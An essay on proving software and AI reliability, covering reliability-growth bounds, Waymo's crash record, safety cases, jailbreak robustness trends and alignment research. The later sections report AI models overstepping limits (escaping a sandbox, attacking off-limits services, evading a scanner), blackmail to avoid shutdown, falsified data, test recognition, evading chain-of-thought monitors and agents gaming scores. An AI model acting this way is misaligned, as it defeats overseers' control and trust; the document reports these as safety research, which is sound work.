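After ten successes, the estimated probability that the next trial succeeds is 11/12, which is far too low for an airliner. Another reason for confidence is that several teams wrote the program separately, so the other versions can outvote a faulty one. In experiments, this helped less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, because some inputs are difficult for every team. Combining these reasons gives somewhat more confidence, but still not enough for an airliner.

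Software also has no good equivalent of the safety factor. A bridge builder can design for heavier loads than anyone expects. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software usually fails because of a particular, non-obvious combination of events, not because some identifiable stress is too high, so its designers don't know what to strengthen it against.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited the subject after computers became fast enough to simulate very long tests. They still thought their main conclusion was right. Testers could now run enough hours of testing, but had to worry more about whether the simulator was realistic and whether the program that checked the results was correct. They also said they had not set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The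 Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, agrees that engineers can measure software reliability in some meaningful cases, though probably not in all, and warns that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

Testers can also search for failures instead of waiting for them. Dietterich describes an experiment on a runway-detection system in which 57% of the samples from a guided search were failures, compared with 0.6% of ordinary random samples. To estimate the real failure rate, the tester weights each failure by P/Q, where P is the probability of that situation in normal use and Q is the probability that the search would produce it. This method needs far fewer tests than random sampling. However, P comes from the designers' model of normal use, so the estimate omits any situation missing from that model, however dangerous it is.

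### Why debugging gives diminishing returns

Developers normally repair the faults they find. Reliability growth is the fall in a system's failure rate that results. In the 1960s James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed that the failure rates of quite different machines fell in a similar way. Larry Crow later turned the pattern into a statistical model. The failure rate after t hours of testing and repair is roughly

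c × t^(−α)

where c depends on the machine and α measures how well the repairs work. If α is 0.5, four times as much testing halves the failure rate.

In Littlewood and Strigini's data for a military-style command and control program, total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated time to the next failure grew only 3.6 times. The estimated time to the next failure therefore grew as total running time raised to the power of about 0.53. If that trend continued, making the program ten times more reliable would take nearly 80 times as much testing.

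The slowdown occurs because testers meet the frequent faults first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it makes less difference. In some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Repairs can also add faults. Evidence from some large systems suggests that, after many repairs, the next repair is as likely to make the program worse as better.

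Butler and Finelli checked whether reliability growth could make long tests unnecessary. They used a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 98% to less than 0.1% as developers removed its first few bugs. Even if that rapid improvement continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet an aircraft standard, and the last of them would take about 340,000 years to appear.

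### A limit on the harm from remaining faults

A curve fitted to past failures may not continue. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, found a bound that doesn't depend on such a curve. Suppose a fault causes λ failures per hour, and developers remove it the first time it shows. The chance that it is still there after t hours is e^(−λt), so on average it adds λe^(−λt) to the failure rate. After 10,000 hours this gives:

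| How often the fault causes a failure | Chance that it is still there | Failures it adds per million hours, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 hours | 0.005% | 0.05 |
| Once in 10,000 hours | 37% | 37 |
| Once in a million hours | 99% | 1 |

Developers have almost certainly found the frequent fault, and the very rare one does little damage. The worst fault lies between them. To find it, set the derivative of λe^(−λt) with respect to λ to zero:

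(1 − λt)e^(−λt) = 0, so λ = 1/t

The contribution of this fault is 1/(e·t), where e is about 2.718, and no other fault can contribute more. If the software starts with N faults, its expected failure rate after t hours is therefore at most

N/(e·t)

With 100 faults and 10,000 hours of use, the bound is about one failure per 270 hours, and calculating it doesn't require knowing how often each fault occurs. But software with 100 faults would need 37 billion hours of use before the bound guaranteed no more than one failure per billion hours.

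According to Bishop and Bloomfield, the real failure rate is usually lower than the bound, by up to about a factor of ten. They compared the bound with records from experiments and industry, and most agreed with it reasonably well. For a telephone exchange that improved from about one failure a day to about one a year, a refined version of the bound predicted the improvement to within a factor of three. The records came mainly from mass-produced industrial systems, which fit the theory's assumptions best.

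Those assumptions are that people keep using the software in the same way, that developers notice and correct every fault the first time it causes a failure, and that a repair neither adds faults nor affects the remaining ones. Small departures have limited effects. If developers can correct a fault only after it has caused five failures, the bound becomes five times as high. When customers find a new use for the software, operating time counts from zero for the faults that only this use exposes. In the telephone data, reliability seems to have dropped when companies installed exchanges at new sites.

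A more serious exception is software with an unlimited number of extremely small faults, because testing and repair would not lower its failure rate. A neural network may be closer to this than an ordinary program is. A programmer can often trace an ordinary program's error to a faulty line, but a chatbot's errors may be spread over countless kinds of rarely asked questions. Nobody has a sound way of counting such faults, so N is unknown.

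### How retraining affects the bound

Retraining changes both N and t. It may remove many old faults at once, but any new faults have had no time to show themselves. The table continues the example of software that began with 100 faults and has run for 10,000 hours. It gives the shortest average time between failures that the bound allows:

| What developers do after 10,000 hours | 100 hours later | 10,000 hours later |
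|---|---|---|
| Leave the system alone | 275 hours | 540 hours |
| Retrain it, which adds 20 faults | 13 hours | 390 hours |
| Replace it with a new model that has 100 faults of its own | 2.7 hours | 270 hours |

Adding only 20 faults makes the guarantee about twenty times worse at first, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the new faults. The retrained system might be better than the old one from its first day, but its developers can't show that from the old system's record unless they have some independent reason to believe that retraining left most behaviour unchanged.

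Testing before release reduces the problem, because test hours also count if the tests resemble real use. Often the tests don't resemble it closely enough. Bishop and Povyakalo's *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* studies how much confidence remains when tests and use differ. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests, of which 9,900 are ordinary questions and 100 are medical emergencies. By the 3/t rule, with tests in place of hours, it fails at most 0.03% of the time. But if half of its users have emergencies, only the 100 emergency tests apply to that half, and the bound for them is 3%. The model could then be failing 1.5% of all its users.

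### An illustrative model of new and old failure modes

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows when developers could keep up with a system that never stops changing. Suppose that a new failure modes appear each year, as a result of retraining, new tools and new uses. Developers find and remove a share k of the stock of undiscovered ones. The stock, S, stops changing when the two flows are equal:

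a = kS, so S = a/k

If 100 new failure modes appear each year (a = 100) and developers find half the stock each year (k = 1/2), the stock settles at 200, whatever its starting size. So an endless supply of new failure modes, which Landry expects of a superintelligence, doesn't by itself make the stock grow. But if a rises by 20% every year while k stays the same, the stock eventually grows by 20% a year too. To hold it steady, developers would have to raise k in proportion to a, which they can't do indefinitely because they can't find more than the whole stock.

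A single value of k also hides the difference between common and rare failures. Suppose that 90 of the 100 new failure modes each year are common, and developers find 90% of the undiscovered common modes each year. The number of undiscovered common modes settles at 100. The other 10 new modes are rare, and developers find only 1% of the undiscovered rare modes each year. Undiscovered rare modes outnumber common ones after about 11 years and keep increasing for centuries, towards 1,000. Users would see a steady and fairly low number of faults, while most of the faults they had not seen would be rare ones. Whether this is dangerous depends on how much harm a rare failure does.

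### What a billion users can find

AI developers can accumulate the operating hours needed to detect rare failures much faster than aircraft makers can. Suppose a chatbot has a billion weekly users who each spend an hour a week with it. Together they would use it for three billion hours in three weeks. If the chatbot told people to mix bleach with ammonia once in 100 million hours, it would do so about ten times a week, and someone would probably notice. This supports OpenAI's case for releasing models widely.

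The hours of use are evidence of safety only if users recognise and report failures. If one failure in 1,000 leads to a report, three billion hours provide about as much evidence as three million hours with every failure reported. Some harms, such as those from prolonged flattering conversation, would also take years to appear. Ordinary use also reveals little about how well the system withstands attackers, who look for the one input in a billion that works.

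Some failures may occur only during a war, a banking panic or an election, which would affect all copies of the model together. If a billion people use the model for three weeks without such an event, they provide only three weeks of evidence about these failures. Developers will probably have changed the model by the time one occurs.

Wide use also raises the standard that a model has to meet. Suppose people use it for H hours a year, and T years have passed without a certain kind of disaster. By the 3/t rule, the rate is at most 3/(H·T) per hour. Multiplying by the H hours of the next year gives a chance of disaster of at most about

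3/T

To show from experience alone that the chance of a model causing a global catastrophe in the coming year is below 1%, developers would need 300 years without one, and they would have to leave the model unchanged throughout. Having more users wouldn't shorten that time, because extra use provides more evidence but also more opportunities for a catastrophe. For failures of this size, the evidence therefore has to come from something other than the absence of past failures.

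### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, probably has the best measured safety record of any learning system that can easily kill people. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and they add about 50 million each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than Waymo's estimate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

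Over the whole distance, those rates imply about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Chance can't explain a difference this large. For crashes that cause serious injury or death, Waymo reports a 95% reduction. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* puts this at 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%, even if the human figure is exactly right.

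Deaths are rarer still. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation estimated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they kill no more often than American drivers do. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the 3/t rule gives 275 million miles. Waymo has covered almost that distance, but *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of one of its cars, fell into the road and was killed by another vehicle. If that death counts, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock estimated that measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, which Waymo would need 44 years to drive at its present pace.

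The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, has independently checked part of Waymo's record. Its study of 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 found 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers had, according to Clubic. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher. The study probably covered few miles there, since it ended before Waymo opened its Austin service to the public in 2025, but a good record in one place still doesn't guarantee a good record in another.

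Critics have several objections to Waymo's own comparison. One is that the company raises the injury figure for human drivers by 32% because people don't report every crash to the police. Without this correction, Waymo's figure would still be about three quarters lower. Another objection is that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). An empty car has nobody inside to injure, which lowers the injury rate without any improvement in the driving. But this can't explain why Waymo's cars had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians.

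Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) describes the objection that many human drivers have old cars, so comparing them with Waymo may partly measure the benefit of automatic emergency braking. This matters more to someone choosing between a robotaxi and a new car with a careful driver than to a city that wants fewer injuries on its streets now. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that totals can serve as publicity and hide unusual cases. David Harkey, the head of the insurers' institute, thinks current crash data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

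Waymo has also changed its software many times during those 271 million miles, so the total covers a series of versions, and the latest could have a better or worse rate than the overall figure. Treating the versions as one system is reasonable if each differs little from the last, and regulators use the records of earlier airliners in the same way. The company still has to be careful when conditions change. In May 2026 it paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handled construction sites, although federal data showed no crashes of this kind in Phoenix.

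The success therefore depends partly on what Waymo measures. A crash is easy to recognise, the law requires the company to report it, and human drivers provide a standard for comparison. Waymo estimates that human drivers have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, often enough for a fleet to collect good statistics within months. Even this record is short by aviation standards. If Waymo's cars averaged 20 miles per hour, they have driven for about 14 million hours, about 1/200 of the three billion needed to show a failure rate of no more than one per billion hours.

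### Safety cases

Tests alone can't support the strongest claims, so engineers in several industries use safety cases, which combine tests with other reasons for confidence. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains how this works and what it would require for AI. Bloomfield and Rushby have worked on critical software for decades, and Bloomfield was among the first to propose structured safety cases.

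A safety case divides its main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby want the smaller claims to logically imply the larger one. Reviewers can attach a doubt, called a defeater, to any part of the case. Before anyone accepts the case, its writers have to refute each doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk. This process is meant to counter complacency and confirmation bias.

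The hardest step is usually inferring what people want to know from what testers measured. Suppose testers make 10,000 attempts to get a model's help with a chemical weapon, and all of them fail. The 3/t rule then puts an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the success rate of similar attempts. But the public wants to know whether a determined attacker will fail, and to answer that, developers need a theory of how attackers' attempts relate to the testers'. Bloomfield and Rushby think that AI testing lacks such theories and that its usual methods therefore deliver "very low confidence".

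They prefer arguments from design wherever possible. For example, a civil nuclear reactor can't explode like an atomic bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. That argument is much more convincing than a calculation that a meltdown is very unlikely to bring enough fuel together in the wrong shape. For AI, they suggest surrounding the model with simple guards like those in run-time assurance, because engineers can make a stronger case for the guards than for the model itself.

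A safety case also has to cover the right hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft has had an accident because its software failed to meet its specification. The accidents involving software came from requirements that left out a hazard, such as the failure of a single sensor on the 737 MAX. They similarly criticize the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal because it includes little about how engineers would identify hazards. Identifying them is especially difficult for a general-purpose model because its developers don't know what customers will use it for. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that developers work through a range of representative uses in detail.

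A safety case goes out of date when the system changes. One proposed remedy is software that automatically adds new test results to the argument. This would save a lot of work, but passing the same tests doesn't guarantee that the same argument holds. For example, if a new model has learned to recognise a test, a good result no longer supports the claim it once supported.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases for training runs. Starting before release makes sense, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test, which a safety case for released products alone would not have covered. But a developer writing such a case can't test the finished model, because it doesn't exist yet. The developer can present good evidence about things that stay the same while the weights change, such as how well the computers are isolated, which tools the model can reach, and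 how quickly someone can stop the run. The developer can only infer from earlier models what the finished model will be able to do and how it will behave.

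## Whether lessons from one generation of AI models hold for the next

How much developers can infer about a new model from earlier ones depends on the kind of lesson they learned. A patch corrects one fault in one model, a method also works on later models, and a theory predicts faults that nobody has seen yet. Aircraft engineers learned all three kinds about metal fatigue. Strengthening the Comet's windows would have been a patch. Testing a fresh cabin for fatigue was a method that any manufacturer could use. Theories of how cracks grow now let engineers estimate the life of a part before it flies.

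The share of knowledge that carries over matters a great deal. Suppose developers learn the same amount, L, from each generation, and a share r of everything they know still applies to the next. Their stock of useful knowledge, S, settles when they gain as much as they lose:

S = rS + L, so S = L/(1 − r)

The two 2026 models of AI risk described earlier multiply the hazard by e^(−S), and a year of safety research at their reference rate adds about 1 to S. With a new model generation every year, this gives:

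| Share of knowledge that carries over | Stock of knowledge | Hazard, compared with knowing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 37% |
| Half | 2 | 14% |
| Nine tenths | 10 | 0.005% |

Nobody has measured r for frontier AI, but tests of successive models give some idea of what carries over and what doesn't.

### Safeguards against misuse

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 frontier systems by late 2025. Its testers pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system and more than seven hours in the second, about 40 times as long. A publicly known weakness was enough to defeat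 the first system, but the second required a new attack.

AISI credits the improvement to extra layers of defence, including better safety training and separate programs that monitor conversations as they happen. These programs could well remain useful for later models, because developers can add them to a new model without understanding its weights. But the comparison covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects, and AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

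Progress has been much slower for some companies and some kinds of misuse. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, an AISI researcher attributes the gains to developers' effort and investment, not to more capable models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, supports this. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated that the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models varied more than a hundredfold. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to jailbreak. Methods for protecting models exist, but some companies use them better than others, just as some countries' airlines remain much more dangerous than others'.

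The effort needed to jailbreak a model doesn't rise with every release either. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for malicious hacking requests in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of work. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. AISI needed a similar time, seven hours, for biological misuse in 2025, but the subjects differ too much for the two figures to show a trend.

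OpenAI reported further gains for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted most of a fixed set of attacks that had defeated earlier models. Such a comparison favours the new model. Suppose two models each give in to 1% of attacks, but to mostly different ones. If testers collect 1,000 attacks that defeated the first model, the second will resist about 990 of them, even though it is no safer than the first.

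OpenAI partly avoided this problem by testing Astra against attacking programs that were not used in its training. Astra also did better than earlier models against these, including those that adapted to its answers. An outside company, Gray Swan, tried 1,810 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. When attackers had 15 attempts at each scenario, their estimated success rate was 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra. This is good evidence that training against one set of attacks helps against others.

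### The long record on adversarial examples

Researchers have studied a simpler problem for longer. In 2013 they found that a neural network could misidentify a picture after changes too small for people to notice. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples. Many researchers then proposed defences, and others kept defeating them. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from papers accepted at a leading conference, and defeated six completely and a seventh partly. Two years later, Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated another 13.

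One method that has lasted is adversarial training, which adds pictures altered to fool the network to its training data. The best networks still use it. On a standard collection of small pictures, their accuracy under attack rose from about 45% in 2017 to about 74% in 2024, while people score about 90%. Safety knowledge therefore accumulated, but a decade of work did not solve even this simplified problem.

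In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Javier Rando and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, argued that language models are harder to defend than image classifiers, and that their defenses are harder to test. In research on image classifiers, an attacker may change each pixel only slightly, and everyone knows the right answer. An attacker can send a language model any text, and people may disagree about whether the reply is harmful. Companies also change their systems often, which makes tests hard to repeat. Rando and colleagues warned that another decade of work might produce no meaningful progress.

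Their warning is compatible with the AISI results, because a defence can become much harder to defeat without becoming secure. In OpenAI's automated tests of prompt injection, the share of attempts that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs about 18 attempts for an even chance of success at the lower rate and about 330 at the higher one. That would stop many casual attackers, but a program can make 330 attempts very quickly unless someone notices and blocks it. Making attacks harder may be good enough against misuse, but it offers less protection against a model that looks for weaknesses itself and can keep trying for days.

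### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company let some staff use it under monitoring. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met an obstacle, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, it was told to post its results only to an internal channel, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted them publicly. In another, it got past a scanner that had blocked it from retrieving other systems' private solutions.

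OpenAI's existing evaluations had not revealed these failures. Many safety controls check one action at a time, and a long series of acceptable actions can still have an unacceptable result. OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes:

- It turned the failures it had seen into new evaluations.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole series of actions and can pause the work.
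- It gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one of the missed actions, the model tried to stop every program it had permission to stop, which did no harm only because the command never ran. OpenAI also found that a model that did better on the new evaluations behaved better in use. By 20 July 2026, several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had not seen this model seriously evade the safeguards again. The attack on Hugging Face took place that month.

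This is how repeated refinement is supposed to work, and the new tests are useful beyond this model because developers can run them on later ones. But OpenAI gave no failure rates from before and after the changes, and the replay used situations its engineers already knew about. A test built from past failures also wasn't available before those failures happened, when the company needed it most. The long-running model's persistence was a new ability, and it led to failures that evaluations of less persistent models had not prepared anyone for.

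### How far the lessons carried over to Astra

GPT-6 Astra gave OpenAI a chance to see whether its training methods worked on a new model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned and more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor. Several tests in the system card compare how the two behave when they meet a restriction:

| Behaviour tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
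|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a safety reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or a refusal of access | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits service when the assigned task was extremely hard | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions left on a message board | 52% | 0% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after it finished training Astra. It designed the third after the Hugging Face attack, and did not train Astra on copies of it. Astra's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, so the results suggest that this lesson carried over to unfamiliar situations. OpenAI warns that even if Astra never fails in a test, it may not respect every restriction elsewhere.

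The company also replayed 54,218 earlier coding tasks by its employees and simulated what each model would have done next. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. If flags occur independently, the difference of 39 has a standard error of about √(73 + 34) ≈ 10, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the system card, objects that tests on everyday tasks can't support general claims about alignment. That objection is fair, but it is still useful for a developer to know that employees' routine work produces fewer dangerous actions.

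Apollo Research, an outside group that studies deception by AI systems, was less reassured. In one simulated task, it found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But at its highest effort setting, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in about half of Apollo's samples. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

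AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. In a later AISI comparison, which The Next Web covered on 28 September, a pre-release version of Astra completed such attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Astra, the newer model, therefore did worse on this test, though this may be partly because it succeeded more often when it tried. Astra also often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions.

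According to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The tests found the problem before release. But staying within scope was one of the main things OpenAI said it had improved in the previous version, Astra, and that improvement did not reliably carry over. Lessons can apparently be lost between closely related versions as well as between very different model generations.

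### Reading a model's written reasoning

Today's leading models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it to find misbehaviour that the final answer doesn't reveal. If a model does badly on a safety test, for example, its reasoning may show whether it was unable to do better or held back on purpose. Many recent safety methods rely on reading this reasoning, and they work only while models reason in words and write down the steps that matter.

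OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought was substantially less useful for monitoring than that of earlier models. Astra can do more without writing anything down, has more control over what it writes, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that it could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so secret misbehaviour is probably limited to tasks that need little written reasoning.

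The tasks that models can do without written reasoning are getting harder. The news site Transformer reports that AISI found Astra could solve mathematics problems this way that would take a human expert about half an hour, about ten times as long as the problems GPT-5.6 Sol could manage. OpenAI has no plans to let customers switch off Astra's reasoning, but a model that doesn't need to write its thoughts down could also leave some of them out of the reasoning it does write.

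OpenAI doesn't fully know why Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful results. The company is fairly confident that it did not reward or punish the reasoning itself in any significant way. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concerns about Astra's "looped" design, in which information can pass through the same layers of the network several times before the model produces a word. OpenAI is quite confident that this design didn't cause the increased control. The experts Fortune spoke to were mainly worried that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

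The decline also weakens some of the evidence that Astra is better aligned. In the simulation of employees' coding tasks, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by examining the models' chains of thought. If Astra misbehaved as often as Sol but revealed it in its chain of thought only half as often, OpenAI would have found about half as much misbehaviour in Astra. The decline can't explain Astra's result in the test with the off-limits service, because an attack would have been visible in its actions. Much of the safety knowledge about chains of thought may therefore be of little help with later models, just as rules of thumb for aluminium aircraft were of little help to engineers working with composites. OpenAI expects that similar declines in future models would soon significantly reduce its confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

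### Anthropic's risk ratings

Anthropic gives its models an overall rating for alignment risk. The ratings reflect how dangerous a misaligned model could be, as well as how well it behaves. In 2026 they moved in the wrong direction:

| Model | Anthropic's description of the risk |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Very low but not negligible |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (June) | Very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
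| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Very low, but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | Low |

Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 was specifically about sabotage, so its wording is not exactly comparable with the rest. The Sonnet rating comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, and the fuller wording for Opus 5 comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*.

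The rating can rise even if newer models behave no worse than older ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. Suppose better training halves the chance that a model tries to do serious harm, but its new abilities make it four times as likely to succeed if it tries. The risk then doubles despite the better training. If the ratings are right, Anthropic's safety methods did not improve fast enough in 2026 to offset its models' growing abilities.

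The ratings are judgments expressed in words, so they may be wrong. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic's "very low" risk rating for an earlier model rested on tests that may not have measured alignment well. The model sometimes recognised tests, and the AI systems that judged its behaviour were very similar to it. The paper claims that Anthropic's reassurance went further than its evidence, not that the model was unsafe. A company could also raise a rating because it had become more careful. The change from "very low" to "low" is a warning sign, but nobody can calculate from it how much the risk grew.

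### Whether safety scores measure more than capability

A model's safety score may rise without any gain in safety knowledge. A model that knows more facts, for example, will usually score better on a test of truthfulness, even if its developers did nothing to make it more honest. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues calculated a general capability score for dozens of models from standard tests, then compared it with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. Companies could therefore present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing.

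If a safety benchmark has a correlation of 0.9 with capability, capability accounts for 81% of the variation in models' scores. Developers could then expect most of the improvement to come from greater capability, without any safety research. But when AISI compared models' capability with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation. Improvements in resistance are therefore better evidence that developers have learned something.

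Some safety properties may get worse as capability rises. Astra, for example, needs less written reasoning, so monitors have less to read. A developer that combined truthfulness, resistance to attack and monitorability into a single safety score could report steady progress while monitorability declined, which separate scores would reveal.

### Automated alignment research

Researchers can rule out the effect of capability by training one model in different ways and seeing which works best. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study for Anthropic, gave this work to AI agents. It covered ten known failures, including deception, flattery of users, invented facts and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research,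 proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score and then tried again.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that improved from 60% to 70% would have closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark doesn't improve. With an ordinary average, a method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would still score 40%. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

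For all ten failures, the top method improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times the size, and they reduced most of the failures in longer simulated conversations. Results from work on only one benchmark did not carry over. Engineers are similarly advised to test a structure under several kinds of load, because a design that suits only one may fail under another.

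Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in safety research to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. The human ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human one on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because people couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas each agent team's winning method was the best of about 150 attempts.

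In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a set of simulated audits, while the released model, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. A weaker model can therefore help align a somewhat stronger one, at least for failures that people already know how to test for.

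These results could make it less important for knowledge to carry over. If agents can find a new solution to a known failure within two days, developers lose little when the old one stops working. But the agents need a benchmark to work on, so they can't help with a failure that nobody has noticed. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. They propose training a program to predict the failures of the next model generation from those of earlier ones, which would be a step towards the kind of theory that alignment research lacks.

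Agents may also make mistakes that nobody notices. In the August study, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted a method in the hope of a lucky score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) focuses more on the danger of honest errors. It argues that much alignment research depends on judgments that people find hard to check. A series of AI systems, each helping to align the next, might produce a convincing but false case that the last one is safe.

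Using more agents may not help if they think alike. Suppose each of ten reviewers has a 30% chance of missing a certain flaw. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about six times in a million, but if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they will all miss it 30% of the time. A commenter on a post by Jan Leike similarly argued that human science corrects its errors partly because different groups make different mistakes.

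### Leike and Hubinger on the same evidence

Leike and Evan Hubinger both work on alignment at Anthropic, and they have drawn different lessons from its recent models. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, Leike wrote that he was more optimistic than ever before. He had become nervous in early 2025, when models trained with more reinforcement learning often lied or cheated. Anthropic's automated audits then found much less misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, than in the models released in May, and even less in Claude Opus 4.5, released in November. OpenAI's and Google's models had also improved.

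Anthropic added some new training examples and rewards to stop agents from doing things such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. These simple measures cut the rate of such behaviour to nearly zero in Sonnet 4.5, and Leike wrote that it had stayed there since. This is some of the clearest evidence that an alignment method can keep working for more than one release, though it covers only a few months and comes from the company that made the models. Anthropic also found that removing one set of training data made Opus 4.5 both less likely to recognise tests and better behaved. Leike took this as a sign that recognising tests accounted for little of the improvement.

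In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Hubinger also thought that most current models were fairly well aligned, but he argued that developers had so far met only the easy versions of the problem. People could still read what a model did and see whether it was wrong, and bad behaviour was mostly easy to notice. He used his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, on which alignment might be like building steam engines, like the Apollo Moon landings, or like a mathematical problem that nobody may ever solve. Removing visible faults is enough if alignment is like building steam engines, but Hubinger thought that little of the evidence so far ruled out a problem as hard as Apollo.

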